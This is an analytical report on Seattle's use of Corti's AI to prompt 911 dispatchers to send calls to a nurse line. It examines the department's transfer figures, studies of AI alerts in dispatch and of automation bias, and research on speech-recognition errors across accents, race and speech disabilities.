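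When the council approved CAD, it asked the department to find ways to measure the system's effect on equity. The department proposed three measures, including response times by neighborhood and whether the warnings that crews store about particular addresses fall more often on vulnerable people, but gave no deadline. More than a year after the vote, it had not analyzed any of the three. None of them concerned accent or disability, so the same exercise for Corti's AI would have missed much of what worried the technology officer.

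A critical review does not bind the council. A co-chair of the working group complained that councilmembers had left out many of its recommendations on police technology, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023). Councilmembers adopted some public suggestions, including a requirement that the police analyze the tools' effects on equity. The council later approved street cameras for the police although most of the group opposed the pilot as described, The Urbanist reported. If the city had reviewed Corti's AI, the public would almost certainly have learned that it existed. The council might then have asked for error rates by group, but the experience with CAD suggests the department could have been slow to produce them.

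### What Seattle's AI policy adds

When the live prompts began in December 2023, Seattle's AI policy was about a month old. It covered generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, and employees were expected to check the output. The policy would not ordinarily cover a program that sorts calls by whether they are suitable for a nurse. Any duty to consult the public about the prompts was more likely to come from the surveillance ordinance.

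The city's rules are now broader. The AI policy that accompanied Mayor Harrell's 2025 plan includes a racial equity toolkit for new uses. The chief technology officer is responsible for the policy, according to The Urbanist, and also enforces the surveillance ordinance. On the city's current assessment form, which the Seattle Fire Department filled in for the note-taking app, AI includes systems that produce "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and a nurse-line prompt is plainly a recommendation. The form has questions about how much the system does without a person, how people consent, whether they can opt out and what harm errors could cause.

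If the department proposed the prompts today, they would go through a privacy screening. Under the city's form, a finding of high risk means only that the city "may" require an assessment of this kind, though the form commits the city to publishing every assessment. The city would not have to hold a public meeting or council vote unless officials also classed the prompts as surveillance. A requirement for new uses does little about a system that dispatchers have used since 2023, unless the mayor's planned AI framework extends to it.

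The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers AI used on emergency calls whether or not it counts as surveillance. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to set priorities for dispatching medical aid or to triage emergency patients. A company that sells such a system must check its data for bias and design it so that people can oversee it. A public body must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it, and must tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The original text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. A European city that started using live prompts when Seattle did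 would therefore have had no duty under the Act to assess them first.

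## What Seattle's own figures show

When the City Council approved the older dispatch software, it asked the Fire Department for measures of equity. Nobody had a similar chance to ask for them with Corti's AI. On how well the live prompts work, officials have given in public only one percentage, which they later corrected, and one remark by the medical director about consistency.

### The rise in transfers

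The percentage comes from a news release that Corti (2024) issued on August 21, 2024, about eight months after the live prompts began. The release announced new partners and a doubling of the company's revenue. In it, Sayre, the medical director, credited Corti's technology and its prompts with the increase, saying "we now send over 50 percent more referrals to nurse triage lines". Neither he nor the company gave the number of calls or the dates he was comparing.

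In late May 2026, a Fire Department spokesperson told Beekman that the increase was actually 32%. The first figure had overstated it by more than half and gone uncorrected for 21 months. The new figure, as Beekman reported it, also has no starting count or dates.

A Corti spokesperson said the increase was in line with the department's protocols. That is only partly reassuring, because a dispatcher who follows the protocol can still send a seriously ill caller to a nurse if the caller makes the problem sound minor.

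Sayre also said the extra referrals were "significantly relieving our first responders". This is plausible for fire crews, who stay available whenever a nurse takes the call, even if the nurse later orders an AMR ambulance. The reduction in ambulance trips is smaller. The Seattle Fire Department's *Annual Report* (2023) lists more than 15,500 transfers, of which 4,400, about 28%, ended without the need for an ambulance. At that rate, 32 extra transfers would prevent about nine ambulance trips.

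### The yearly totals

The annual reports allow a rough check on the 32%. Dispatchers transferred nearly 6,000 calls in 2022, according to the Seattle Fire Department's *Annual Report* (2022). The 15,500 in the next report could cover 2023 alone or the whole period since the launch in February 2022. The whole period is more likely, because that leaves about 9,500 for 2023, within the department's forecast of 8,000 to 10,000 a year.

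| Year | Transfers to the nurse line | Live prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, from February 8 | Nearly 6,000 | None |
| 2023 | About 9,500, if 15,500 is a running total | From December |
| 2025 | About 8,000 | All year |

On this reading, dispatchers transferred about 18 calls a day in 2022 and 26 in 2023, a rise of roughly 42%. The prompts ran only in the last month of that period, so nearly all of the growth happened without them, presumably as dispatchers got used to a new program. In 2025, with prompts on every shift, dispatchers transferred fewer calls than in 2023. If the 15,500 figure was for 2023 alone, transfers fell by about half.

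The 32% could still be correct. The department may have compared a few months on either side of December 2023, or measured transfers as a share of suitable calls. It may also have used 2022 as the baseline, since 6,000 plus 32% is about 7,900, very close to the 2025 total. Unless that match is a coincidence, the department credited the AI with growth that mostly came before it, and treated 11 months of 2022 as a full year. Monthly counts since February 2022 would show which comparison it made.

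### What a before-and-after count can show

Even with good monthly counts, a before-and-after comparison shows only that dispatchers transferred more calls after a certain date. Other things changed around the same time. In 2023, the department moved to a new release of Corti's call-taking software, and its basic medical responses grew by 3.4%. That growth is far too small to explain a 32% rise in transfers, but more experience with the nurse line could explain much of the rise. To isolate the effect of the prompts, the department could have switched them on for a random half of shifts and compared the two halves.

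The count also doesn't show whether the extra transfers were good for the callers. Suppose transfers rise from 100 a week to 132 and the prompts caused the whole increase. The 32 extra callers may all have had minor problems that a nurse could handle. Or four of them may have needed an ambulance but were transferred because the dispatcher followed a wrong prompt. The total would be 132 in either case, and it wouldn't show whether the software had misheard those four callers because of their accents.

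A net rise of 32 transfers can also hide changes in both directions. Dispatchers might make 50 new transfers because of prompts, but come to rely on the prompts and stop making 18 suitable transfers they would once have made unaided.

If the 8,000 transfers in 2025 included a 32% increase, about 1,900 of them were extra. If 1% of those were mistakes, about 19 people that year would have gone to a nurse when they needed an ambulance.

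### Whether dispatchers follow most prompts

The 32% rise doesn't show how often dispatchers follow the AI's recommendations, though The Next Web took it as a sign that they do so "more often than not". The number of extra transfers is the number of prompts on calls that dispatchers would otherwise have kept, multiplied by the share of those prompts they follow. The department has published neither number. If there were 32 extra transfers, dispatchers could have followed 80% of 40 prompts or 10% of 320.

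Some prompts will also appear on calls that dispatchers were going to transfer anyway. Following those adds nothing to the total. In each of these invented cases, transfers rise from 100 to 132:

| Prompts on calls dispatchers would have transferred anyway | Prompts on other calls | Extra transfers | Share of all prompts followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 32 | 94% |
| 100 | 320 | 32 | 31% |
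| 0 | 320 | 32 | 10% |

The department could calculate the real share of prompts that dispatchers follow from a log of each prompt and what the dispatcher did next. A very high share would suggest that the software is usually right or that dispatchers have stopped checking it. The department would need to know what was wrong with the patients to tell which.

### Dispatchers did not become more consistent

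Sayre gave the other result in an April 2025 talk at a University of British Columbia symposium run by CanSAVE, a Canadian group of emergency-care researchers, which listed him in the 911 session (CanSAVE, 2025). He had hoped the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at more similar rates, but he told the symposium that this did not happen, according to a report on the event that Beekman cites.

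Beekman's account has no numbers for this, but the admission is credible because Sayre had publicly praised the product and had no obvious reason to understate its benefits. The admission also matters because consistency was the department's stated reason for the live prompts.

Transfers to the nurse line can rise without dispatchers becoming more alike in how often they transfer callers. For example, if one dispatcher transfers 5% of callers and another transfers 15%, a 32% increase for both would raise their rates to 6.6% and 19.8%. The second dispatcher would still transfer callers three times as often, and the gap would grow from 10 percentage points to about 13.

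Sayre's finding is also some evidence against The Next Web's inference. The software should prompt all dispatchers at about the same rate, so if they had all followed most of the prompts, those who had rarely used the nurse line would have moved closer to the rest. They did not, which suggests that some dispatchers were ignoring many of the prompts.

Differences between dispatchers and bias in the software affect equity differently. Callers can't choose their dispatcher, so the chance of getting a cautious one should be about the same for every group. Software that mishears a particular accent would disadvantage callers with that accent whichever dispatcher answered. More consistent dispatchers would therefore have made the system fairer only if the prompts were about equally accurate for every group.

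Sayre still said, "We have now validated that this AI system can work," and proposed using it on more serious calls. The department has not published the validation. If he meant that the software runs reliably and dispatchers can use it, that is a weak reason to extend it to calls where a mistake is more likely to kill someone.

### What the department would have to count

In its 2022 annual report, the Seattle Fire Department predicted that the next year's Corti upgrade would provide "unprecedented statistics" for improving efficiency and accuracy. In May 2026, more than two years after that upgrade, the department had no outcome measures to share. It may have plenty of data on how dispatchers handle calls but little on what happened to patients afterward.

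To judge equity, the department would need figures from several stages of a call, each broken down by language, age, disability, race and neighborhood:

| Figure | What a difference between groups could mean |
|---|---|
| Prompts per 100 calls about the same complaint | The software classifies one group's problems as minor more readily |
| Overrides, where the dispatcher rejects a prompt | The software makes more mistakes with one group, or dispatchers trust it less there |
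| Calls that nurses send back to dispatchers | More urgent cases in one group got past both the software and the dispatcher |
| Repeat 911 calls | The first response did not solve the problem, or help was slow |
| Later ambulance trips and hospital admissions | More of one group's transfers were unsuitable |
| Critical illness and deaths | The most serious mistakes fall more heavily on one group |

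None of these figures is enough by itself. Repeat calls, for example, could come from wrong prompts or from late ambulances, and the city does not track how long ambulances ordered by nurses take to arrive. Any comparison also has to be between callers with similar problems. Older people have more heart attacks, so a good system should produce fewer prompts for them.

Some of the breakdowns would be easy, because dispatchers need an address to send help and the use of an interpreter roughly indicates language. Race and disability are harder and would probably have to come from medical records. In 2022 the department's fire prevention staff worked with a vendor on a dashboard that compares fire incidents with race, household income and the languages people speak at home. A similar comparison for nurse-line transfers could start with little more than addresses.

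*Nurse Navigator* (2024), a presentation from Heartland Fire & Rescue in San Diego County about its nurse line, shows one way to estimate the most serious risk. It draws on a study of 119,751 calls from the Dallas area that compared the category a dispatcher assigned to each call with the patient's medical record. Heartland looked up the categories it considered suitable for a nurse. Of the 11,251 patients in those categories, seven, or about one in 1,600, had a critical illness that needed fast treatment.

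At that rate, Seattle's 8,000 transfers a year would include about five such patients. Seattle has its own protocols and uses AI prompts, so its rate could be quite different. The Dallas rate is also based on only seven cases, so the true rate there could be less than half of what the researchers found, or about double.

Such small numbers make it hard to detect unequal treatment from deaths and critical illness alone. A group that accounts for 10% of transfers would have about one case every two years, or one a year if the software doubled that group's risk. Distinguishing that increase from chance would take many years. Repeat calls and overrides should be much more common, so they would reveal a difference between groups sooner.

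### The University of Washington evaluation

Beekman reported that fire officials mentioned an evaluation to the council committee in September 2026. The public has seen no results from it and no protocol, meaning a written plan of what the researchers will measure and how.

A protocol would be useful because officials have described the AI's purpose in different ways. In the 2023 annual report, the fire chief wrote that it would "route calls for service more quickly", while another page describes it as a way to choose the most appropriate resources. Assistant Chief Lombard spoke of consistency, and Sayre spoke of relief for first responders. If the evaluators define effectiveness as more transfers, they could call the program a success without learning whether it is safe or fair.

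The university has at least some of the tools for a better study. *Data system gives EMS leaders real-time insight into 911 response* (University of Washington Department of Emergency Medicine, 2026) describes a system that links dispatch data to patient care records. Catherine Counts, of that department, worked on it with the Fire Department and another city team. According to the announcement, the system has cut data preparation for cardiac arrest research from months to weeks. The announcement does not mention Corti or the nurse line, but researchers could use the linked records to find callers who went to a nurse and later needed a paramedic.

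The linked records would still miss some of the most important cases, because paramedics can only write a record for a patient they reach. Someone who followed a nurse's advice to stay home, or who took an Uber to the hospital, may not appear in the data. To learn what happened to those callers, the evaluators would need records from AMR and the hospitals, and death records for people who never called back.

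It is also unclear how independent the evaluation is. Sayre is both the Fire Department's medical director and a professor of emergency medicine at the university, and he has endorsed Corti in the company's publicity. Officials have not said whether he is involved in the evaluation. His colleagues could do a good study, but others would have more reason to trust it if the protocol and the results by group were public.

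The evaluators have a useful baseline because the nurse line ran for about 22 months before the live AI prompts began. If AMR kept its records from that period, the evaluators can compare outcomes for callers whom dispatchers transferred without AI with outcomes for callers after the prompts began.

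## Controlled trials of AI alerts, and the dispatcher's final say

Nobody has published a trial of Seattle's nurse-line prompts. The closest evidence comes from Copenhagen, where researchers tested an earlier Corti system that analyzed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Michael Sayre, the Seattle Fire Department's medical director, co-wrote the two main papers.

### The Copenhagen test on recorded calls

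Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran Corti's software on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, of which 918 were about a cardiac arrest outside a hospital. The software transcribed each call and judged from the transcript whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. It was trained on one part of the recordings, and the researchers tested it on another, checking its judgments against Denmark's cardiac arrest registry.

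They repeated the measurements on live calls in a later trial:

| | Software, recorded calls | Dispatchers, recorded calls | Software, live calls | Dispatchers, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of cardiac arrests recognized | 84.1% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity: share of other calls correctly left alone | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

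The software was also faster on the recordings, with a median of 44 seconds against 54 for the dispatchers. Most of its alarms were false because cardiac arrests are rare. It wrongly flagged 2.7% of the nearly 108,000 other calls, producing about 2,900 false alarms compared with 772 correct ones.

The researchers also checked whether the software or the dispatchers did worse with particular groups. The software recognized 85% of arrests in men and 83% in women, while dispatchers recognized 73% and 71%. The caller's sex made more difference. The software recognized 87% of arrests when a woman called and 81% when a man did, while dispatchers recognized 74% and 71%. These figures come from raw counts, and men may have called from more confusing situations. But they show that software can outperform dispatchers for both groups and still have a wider gap between the groups. The paper has no figures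 by accent, race or disability.

In 2019, Blomberg and colleagues, including Sayre, wrote that others needed to repeat the test in another emergency service to see whether the results held for other languages and ways of working. The technology officer warned the Fire Department that same year.

### The randomized trial of live alerts

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested how dispatchers responded to alerts, which the recordings could not show. The trial used live calls from September 2018 to the end of 2019. The software recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

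The software processed 169,049 calls, and the researchers randomized 5,242 of its alarms. They removed the false alarms and some other calls, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert on screen and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The alerts did not make dispatchers faster either. Dispatchers took about 103 seconds to recognize an arrest with an alert and 102 without.

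The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points in recognition, but dispatchers without alerts already recognized 90.5% of these arrests, so a gain that large was impossible. The result is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven points.

In 22 cases, the dispatcher failed to recognize an arrest even though the screen showed a correct alert. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not followed the alerts enough and that more training might have helped.

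The false alarms that the researchers removed would have been more useful to Seattle. There were 2,122 in the group that saw alerts and 2,161 in the group that did not. If dispatchers sent a full cardiac arrest team to a larger share of the false alarms in the first group, the difference would measure how often a wrong alert misleads a dispatcher. The paper reports the responses to false alarms only for the two groups combined.

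### What later studies add

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomized trials, one of them the Copenhagen trial, and together they showed no consistent improvement. In eleven, researchers built a model and tested it on past data, but none of these teams used independent data from elsewhere.

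Software has continued to detect cardiac arrest fairly well. In a Swedish follow-up by Byrsell and colleagues, which the review summarizes, software in live use recognized 86% of arrests, taking a median of 72 seconds compared with 94 for dispatchers.

The Copenhagen team also studied the software's mistakes in *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023). According to Lee and colleagues, the cardiac arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or language barriers. This is the most direct published sign that Corti's technology can pose the kind of equity risk the officer described, and it appeared ten months before Seattle's live prompts began. But language barriers also make calls harder for dispatchers, so the finding does not show that the software handled those callers worse than a person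 would have.

The second randomized trial is closer to Seattle's use because it concerned patients with less urgent problems. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which took place at two Swedish dispatch centers. When several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance, a model ranked them by risk. In a random half of these situations, the dispatcher could see which patient the model ranked highest.

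Across 1,245 situations, dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time with the model's advice and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. The researchers defined the sickest patient by a score based on vital signs, such as pulse and breathing, that crews measured on arrival. The improvement is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues caution that rerunning the random step they used to fill in missing data could change whether it is significant.

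Seeing the model's ranking had a much larger effect on the dispatchers' choices. They picked its top-ranked patient in 80.9% of situations when they could see the ranking and in 54.0% when they could not. So advice on a screen can change about a quarter of dispatchers' decisions, even though the Copenhagen alerts changed very few.

### Why the results do not carry over to Seattle

At worst, a false cardiac arrest alert sends an ambulance and a critical care team to someone who doesn't need them. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that obeying every alert would have caught 54 more arrests and increased urgent ambulance dispatches by 2.7%. A system whose alarms are wrong four times out of five can therefore be worth having. The same error rate would be indefensible for nurse-line prompts, because a wrong prompt can withhold an ambulance from someone who needs it.

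In one example of this trade-off from the review, Wang and colleagues compared a model with call center specialists on past calls. The model overestimated urgency for fewer patients than the specialists did (31.1% against 45.7%) but underestimated it for more (8.1% against 6.7%). A department that counted only the ambulances it saved would miss the increase in underestimated patients.

The Swedish trial avoids the riskiest part of Seattle's task, because every patient in it was due to get an ambulance and the model affected only who got the first one. Spangler and colleagues left out patients whom nurses had referred to other care, partly for safety, and they say the model's value for such patients is still unknown. Their model worked from what nurses typed, so a caller's accent could affect it only through the nurse. It covered only patients with a valid Swedish identification number, which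 would exclude many recent arrivals.

The Copenhagen software checked Danish calls for one condition, while Seattle's handles mainly English calls and has to distinguish minor problems from every kind of serious one. Copenhagen's dispatchers are nurses and paramedics, and Seattle's are firefighters with EMT training. Corti may also have changed its models a good deal since 2019. The Copenhagen research shows that the company could build software that recognizes one emergency well, but it gives no error rate for the nurse-line prompts.

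### Whether dispatchers notice wrong prompts

The department has answered most criticism by saying that a trained dispatcher makes every decision. "That still rests with the dispatcher," Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the council committee, as Beekman reported. This protects callers from wrong prompts only if dispatchers notice that a prompt is wrong, have time to question it, and lose nothing by refusing it.

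An obstacle to the first condition is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when other information speaks against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

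Nurses and doctors did somewhat better in an online experiment by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. The 68 participants, 59 of them nurses, read 21 invented cases with AI advice, which contained deliberate errors in 11 cases. They accepted 84% of the correct recommendations but also 50% of the wrong ones, even though they reported less trust in the wrong ones.

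Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people interpreting X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they became 4.8 points less accurate, and students became 9.6 points less accurate. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), a study of ear infections, found that wrong advice misled every group on balance except clinicians with at least 11 years of experience.

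That last result is the best experimental support for the department's position, because its dispatchers are experienced too. But the five or more years of experience they must have is in firefighting, where they can see and touch the patient. On the phone, they have only what the caller tells them. If a man describes his chest pain as indigestion, both the dispatcher and the software have to work from that misleading description.

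None of these experiments took place in a 911 center, and people may be more careless with invented patients. The Swedish trial involved real patients, and the screen showed dispatchers whether the model had high or low confidence in its ranking. The high-confidence rankings were right 78.5% of the time and the low-confidence ones 67.4%, yet dispatchers followed both about equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). Overruling the model did not help on average either. If dispatchers had always followed it, they would have chosen the sickest patient 72.2% of the time instead of 68.3%.

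Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial did not simply obey the alerts, but the alerts they passed over were correct, so the trial is little evidence that dispatchers will catch wrong ones. They had also learned to expect false alerts, since about four in five were false. Seattle's dispatchers are probably in the opposite position, because most calls that draw a nurse-line prompt presumably do involve minor problems, and most prompts will therefore look sensible. After 50 reasonable prompts in a row, a dispatcher has less reason to doubt the next one, much as the radiologists had after 10 correct suggestions.

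Showing the reason for an alert might help a dispatcher spot a mistake. The Copenhagen tool gave no reasons, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), and Seattle officials have described their prompt only as a message that pops up. Dispatchers also need to find out afterward when they were wrong. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment got feedback after every case. In Seattle, Scoggins told the committee that callers on the nurse line "are now out of our system", so a dispatcher who accepts a wrong prompt may never find out unless the nurse sends the call back or the patient dials 911 again.

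### Whether they have time to question a prompt

Dispatchers in Norway told interviewers they felt pressed to keep calls short because of heavy workloads and a target of answering 90% of emergency calls within 10 seconds. *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* (2024) adds that the workload left them less chance to ask a colleague or doctor when in doubt. In earlier research by the same team in Oslo, dispatchers spent a median of only 55 seconds assessing each patient whose stroke they missed.

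Seattle's dispatchers face similar time pressure, at least on serious calls, where the national standard allows 60 seconds to assign a unit. They probably have more time when a caller's problem seems minor. But when a prompt is wrong, the problem only seems minor, and a few more questions would reveal the mistake.

The trials give mixed evidence on whether AI advice cuts those questions short. In Copenhagen, dispatchers recognized a cardiac arrest an average of 20 seconds after an alert they could see and 22 seconds after one that was hidden from them, so they seem to have carried on with their own questions. In Sweden, dispatchers who saw the model's ranking sent the first ambulance after a median of 96 seconds, against 202 seconds for those who did not. Some of the time saved was presumably useful, since patients were waiting, but dispatchers also spent less time weighing one patient against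 another. Spangler and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs confirming.

Prompts can also take attention away from the caller. Fotland, Berge and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation*, gave 22 Norwegian triage nurses software that suggested questions to ask, along with a new way of taking notes. Actors phoned in the same 15 cases before and after the change. The medical quality of the calls rose slightly, from 6.83 to 7.16 on a 10-point scale, and the calls did not get significantly longer. But the nurses were no more accurate in choosing how urgently to respond, and they did worse at finding out where the patient was and making sure the caller understood the decision. The test conditions favored the software, because its developers had trained it on the same 15 cases.

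A nurse-line prompt is only one message, so it should distract a dispatcher less than a changing list of questions. On the evidence so far, Seattle's dispatchers probably have time to refuse a prompt that immediately looks wrong, but they may not have time to investigate one that looks plausible.

### Whether refusing costs them anything

Assistant Chief Chris Lombard said dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt, and his statement is the department's best evidence on the third condition. Emily Brice, co-executive director of the nonprofit Northwest Health Law Advocates, told Beekman that a person should always make the final decision about a caller's care. She warned that giving dispatchers incentives to agree with the AI could weaken this safeguard.

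Dispatchers may have an incentive to accept the AI's prompts even if refusing one carries no formal penalty. The department also uses Corti's AI to check the quality of finished calls, and it has not said whether refusing a prompt counts for or against a dispatcher in those checks. Its medical director has publicly presented a rise in transfers as a success. The fire chief has attributed the nurse line to a shortage of units, which dispatchers can see on a busy night. A dispatcher could reasonably conclude that managers want more transfers.

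Dispatchers also have an incentive to refuse a prompt to transfer a patient, because they may face an investigation or a lawsuit if the patient then dies but are unlikely to get into trouble for sending an ambulance to a sprained ankle. Seattle's dispatchers did not become more consistent after the prompts began, which suggests that some felt free to ignore them.

Even complete freedom to refuse the AI's prompts would not be enough to stop dispatchers from following wrong ones. Choudhury and colleagues gave participants 10 points for each right decision and took away 10 for each wrong one, whether or not they had agreed with the AI. Participants gained nothing by agreeing with bad advice, yet they accepted half of it. Dispatchers who face no penalty for refusing have one less reason to follow a wrong prompt, but they still have to recognize that it is wrong.

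### What a veto cannot repair

Lee and colleagues also recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision, and few people would prefer software that diverted callers on its own. This veto should reduce the harm from wrong prompts in every group, but it does not make the harm equal across groups.

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that wrong prompts occur on 4% of calls from people with a certain accent and 1% of other calls. If dispatchers refuse four out of five wrong prompts in both groups, they still accept wrong prompts on 0.8% of the first group's calls and 0.2% of the other calls, so the first group's risk remains four times as high. If the accent also makes the mistake harder to catch, and dispatchers refuse only half of the wrong prompts in that group, they accept wrong prompts on 2% of its calls, ten times the other group's rate. Individual dispatchers would not see the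 pattern because they each handle one call at a time.

Dispatchers can also only veto prompts that appear. Missing prompts matter less on the nurse line, even if they are more common for one group, because the affected callers mostly get an ambulance anyway.

It would matter far more if the department followed Sayre's proposal and turned on the AI for more serious calls. Suppose dispatchers recognize 95% of cardiac arrests when an alert appears and 60% when none does. If the software gives an alert for 85 of every 100 arrests among most callers, dispatchers will recognize about 90. If a language barrier cuts the alerts to 60, they will recognize 81. Nine more arrests in every hundred would go unrecognized, even though dispatchers respond to alerts in the same way for both groups and keep full authority over every call. The gap would grow if dispatchers came to treat the absence of an alert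 as a sign that nothing was seriously wrong.

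## Tests of speech recognition across accents, disabilities and race

The accuracy of the nurse-line prompts for each caller depends partly on how well Corti's software turns that caller's speech into text. No public test covers this for Seattle's calls, but researchers have tested many other speech recognizers, including leading systems from 2025. Recognizers have improved a good deal since the technology officer's 2019 warning, but they still tend to make more mistakes for Black speakers, people with certain accents and people with badly slurred speech.

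### How researchers count the errors

The usual measure of accuracy is the *word error rate*, which is the number of words a recognizer gets wrong, drops or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. Suppose a caller says, "I have chest pain and my arm hurts," and the recognizer writes, "I have just pain and my arm." It got one of the eight words wrong and dropped another, so the word error rate is 2/8, or 25%.

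If the recognizer had written "I have chest pain arm hurts," the rate would also be 25%, but the transcript would still contain both symptoms. The measure weights every word equally, so it is only a rough guide to whether a transcript is good enough for triage. It can also exceed 100%, because some recognizers add long strings of words that nobody said.

Current systems do well in easy conditions. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports that in tests of English dictation in quiet conditions, Google's Gemini got 2.1% of words wrong, dropped 1.1% and added 3.7%, for a total error rate of about 7%.

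### The 2020 study and a smaller one in Washington State

The best-known comparison by race, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), came out the year after the officer's warning. It tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers, and all five products had a large gap. Black men had the highest rate, at 41%. The products got at least half the words wrong in 23% of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

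The gap in error rates between Black and white speakers seems to have come from pronunciation. It was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so vocabulary and grammar could not explain it. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, who used relatively few features of African American English, had error rates close to those of the white speakers, all of whom lived in California. Race is therefore an imperfect predictor of the recognizer's errors, which are tied to a way of speaking that only some Black Americans use.

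A University of Washington study, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller gap among speakers in the Pacific Northwest. The researchers had four commercial products transcribe word lists read by 16 long-term residents of the region. The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican American speakers. Each group had only four people, so one unusual voice could have changed its average a good deal. The tests date from 2022, and the companies have updated their products since.

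### Race and accent in newer systems

The largest of the recent comparisons covers nine freely available models and about 43,000 short recordings. For the comparison by race, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, used recordings of Americans who had all read the same sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine models. For accents, the researchers used a separate collection of people reading aloud. Two of the models show how much the pattern can vary:

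| Speakers | Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| Black | 10.2% | 8.5% |
| US accent | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| African accent | 13.0% | 8.0% |
| Indian accent | 19.0% | 7.8% |

The Whisper model's error rates for Black and white speakers are nearly equal, but only because both are high. Qwen3 makes three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, but it still makes fewer errors for Black speakers than Whisper does. A city choosing between them would need to know each group's error rate as well as the ratio between the groups.

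Half of Whisper's errors on Indian accents were words it had added. When one speaker said, "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys," Whisper transcribed it as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens." An invented sentence is more dangerous than a garbled one because nothing in it would alert a reader or a second program to the error. A smaller, older version of Whisper made fewer errors on Indian accents, although the newer version was more accurate overall.

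In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for that kind of reversal across the industry. They tested 16 recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, comparing the error rate for a standard US or British accent with the rate for whichever accent had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English, and it narrowed reliably over the four years in only two of the eight sets. The error rate for a minority accent sometimes jumped from one release to the next, in one case by 65 points, while the rate for the standard accent rose much less.

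These gaps are large partly because the researchers picked the worst-served accent each time, and because some of the 16 systems were never among the most accurate. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) pooled many non-native accents, tested seven widely used systems, mostly commercial, and found error rates in English of only 2.2% to 6.8%. Both results can be true, because a good recognizer may handle most second-language speakers well and still fail those with one particular accent.

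Changes in accuracy from one release to the next may matter more for Seattle than average accuracy, because Corti trains its system on the city's calls and can change it. If an update makes recognition worse for one accent, nobody will notice unless someone tests that accent again.

### Impaired speech and older voices

Results vary most among speakers with disabilities. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on 732 recordings of eight people with dysarthria, slurred speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles. The speakers had cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS).

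| Dysarthria | Most accurate service | Least accurate service |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 51.8% | 68.8% |

Only two speakers had mild dysarthria and two had moderate, so the exact figures could be quite different for other people. But the difference between mild and severe is too large to be an accident of the sample. Some of the errors were easy to fix. GPT-4o sometimes switched to another language when transcribing severely slurred speech, and instructing it to write in English cut its error rate from about 60% to 53%.

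Training on impaired speech appears to help much more. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) reports that the winning team reached a word error rate of 8.11% on impaired speech, in a contest built around a large new collection of such recordings. The contest used different speakers, so the figure is not directly comparable with those in the table, but it suggests that a company could serve these callers much better than the products on sale in 2025 did.

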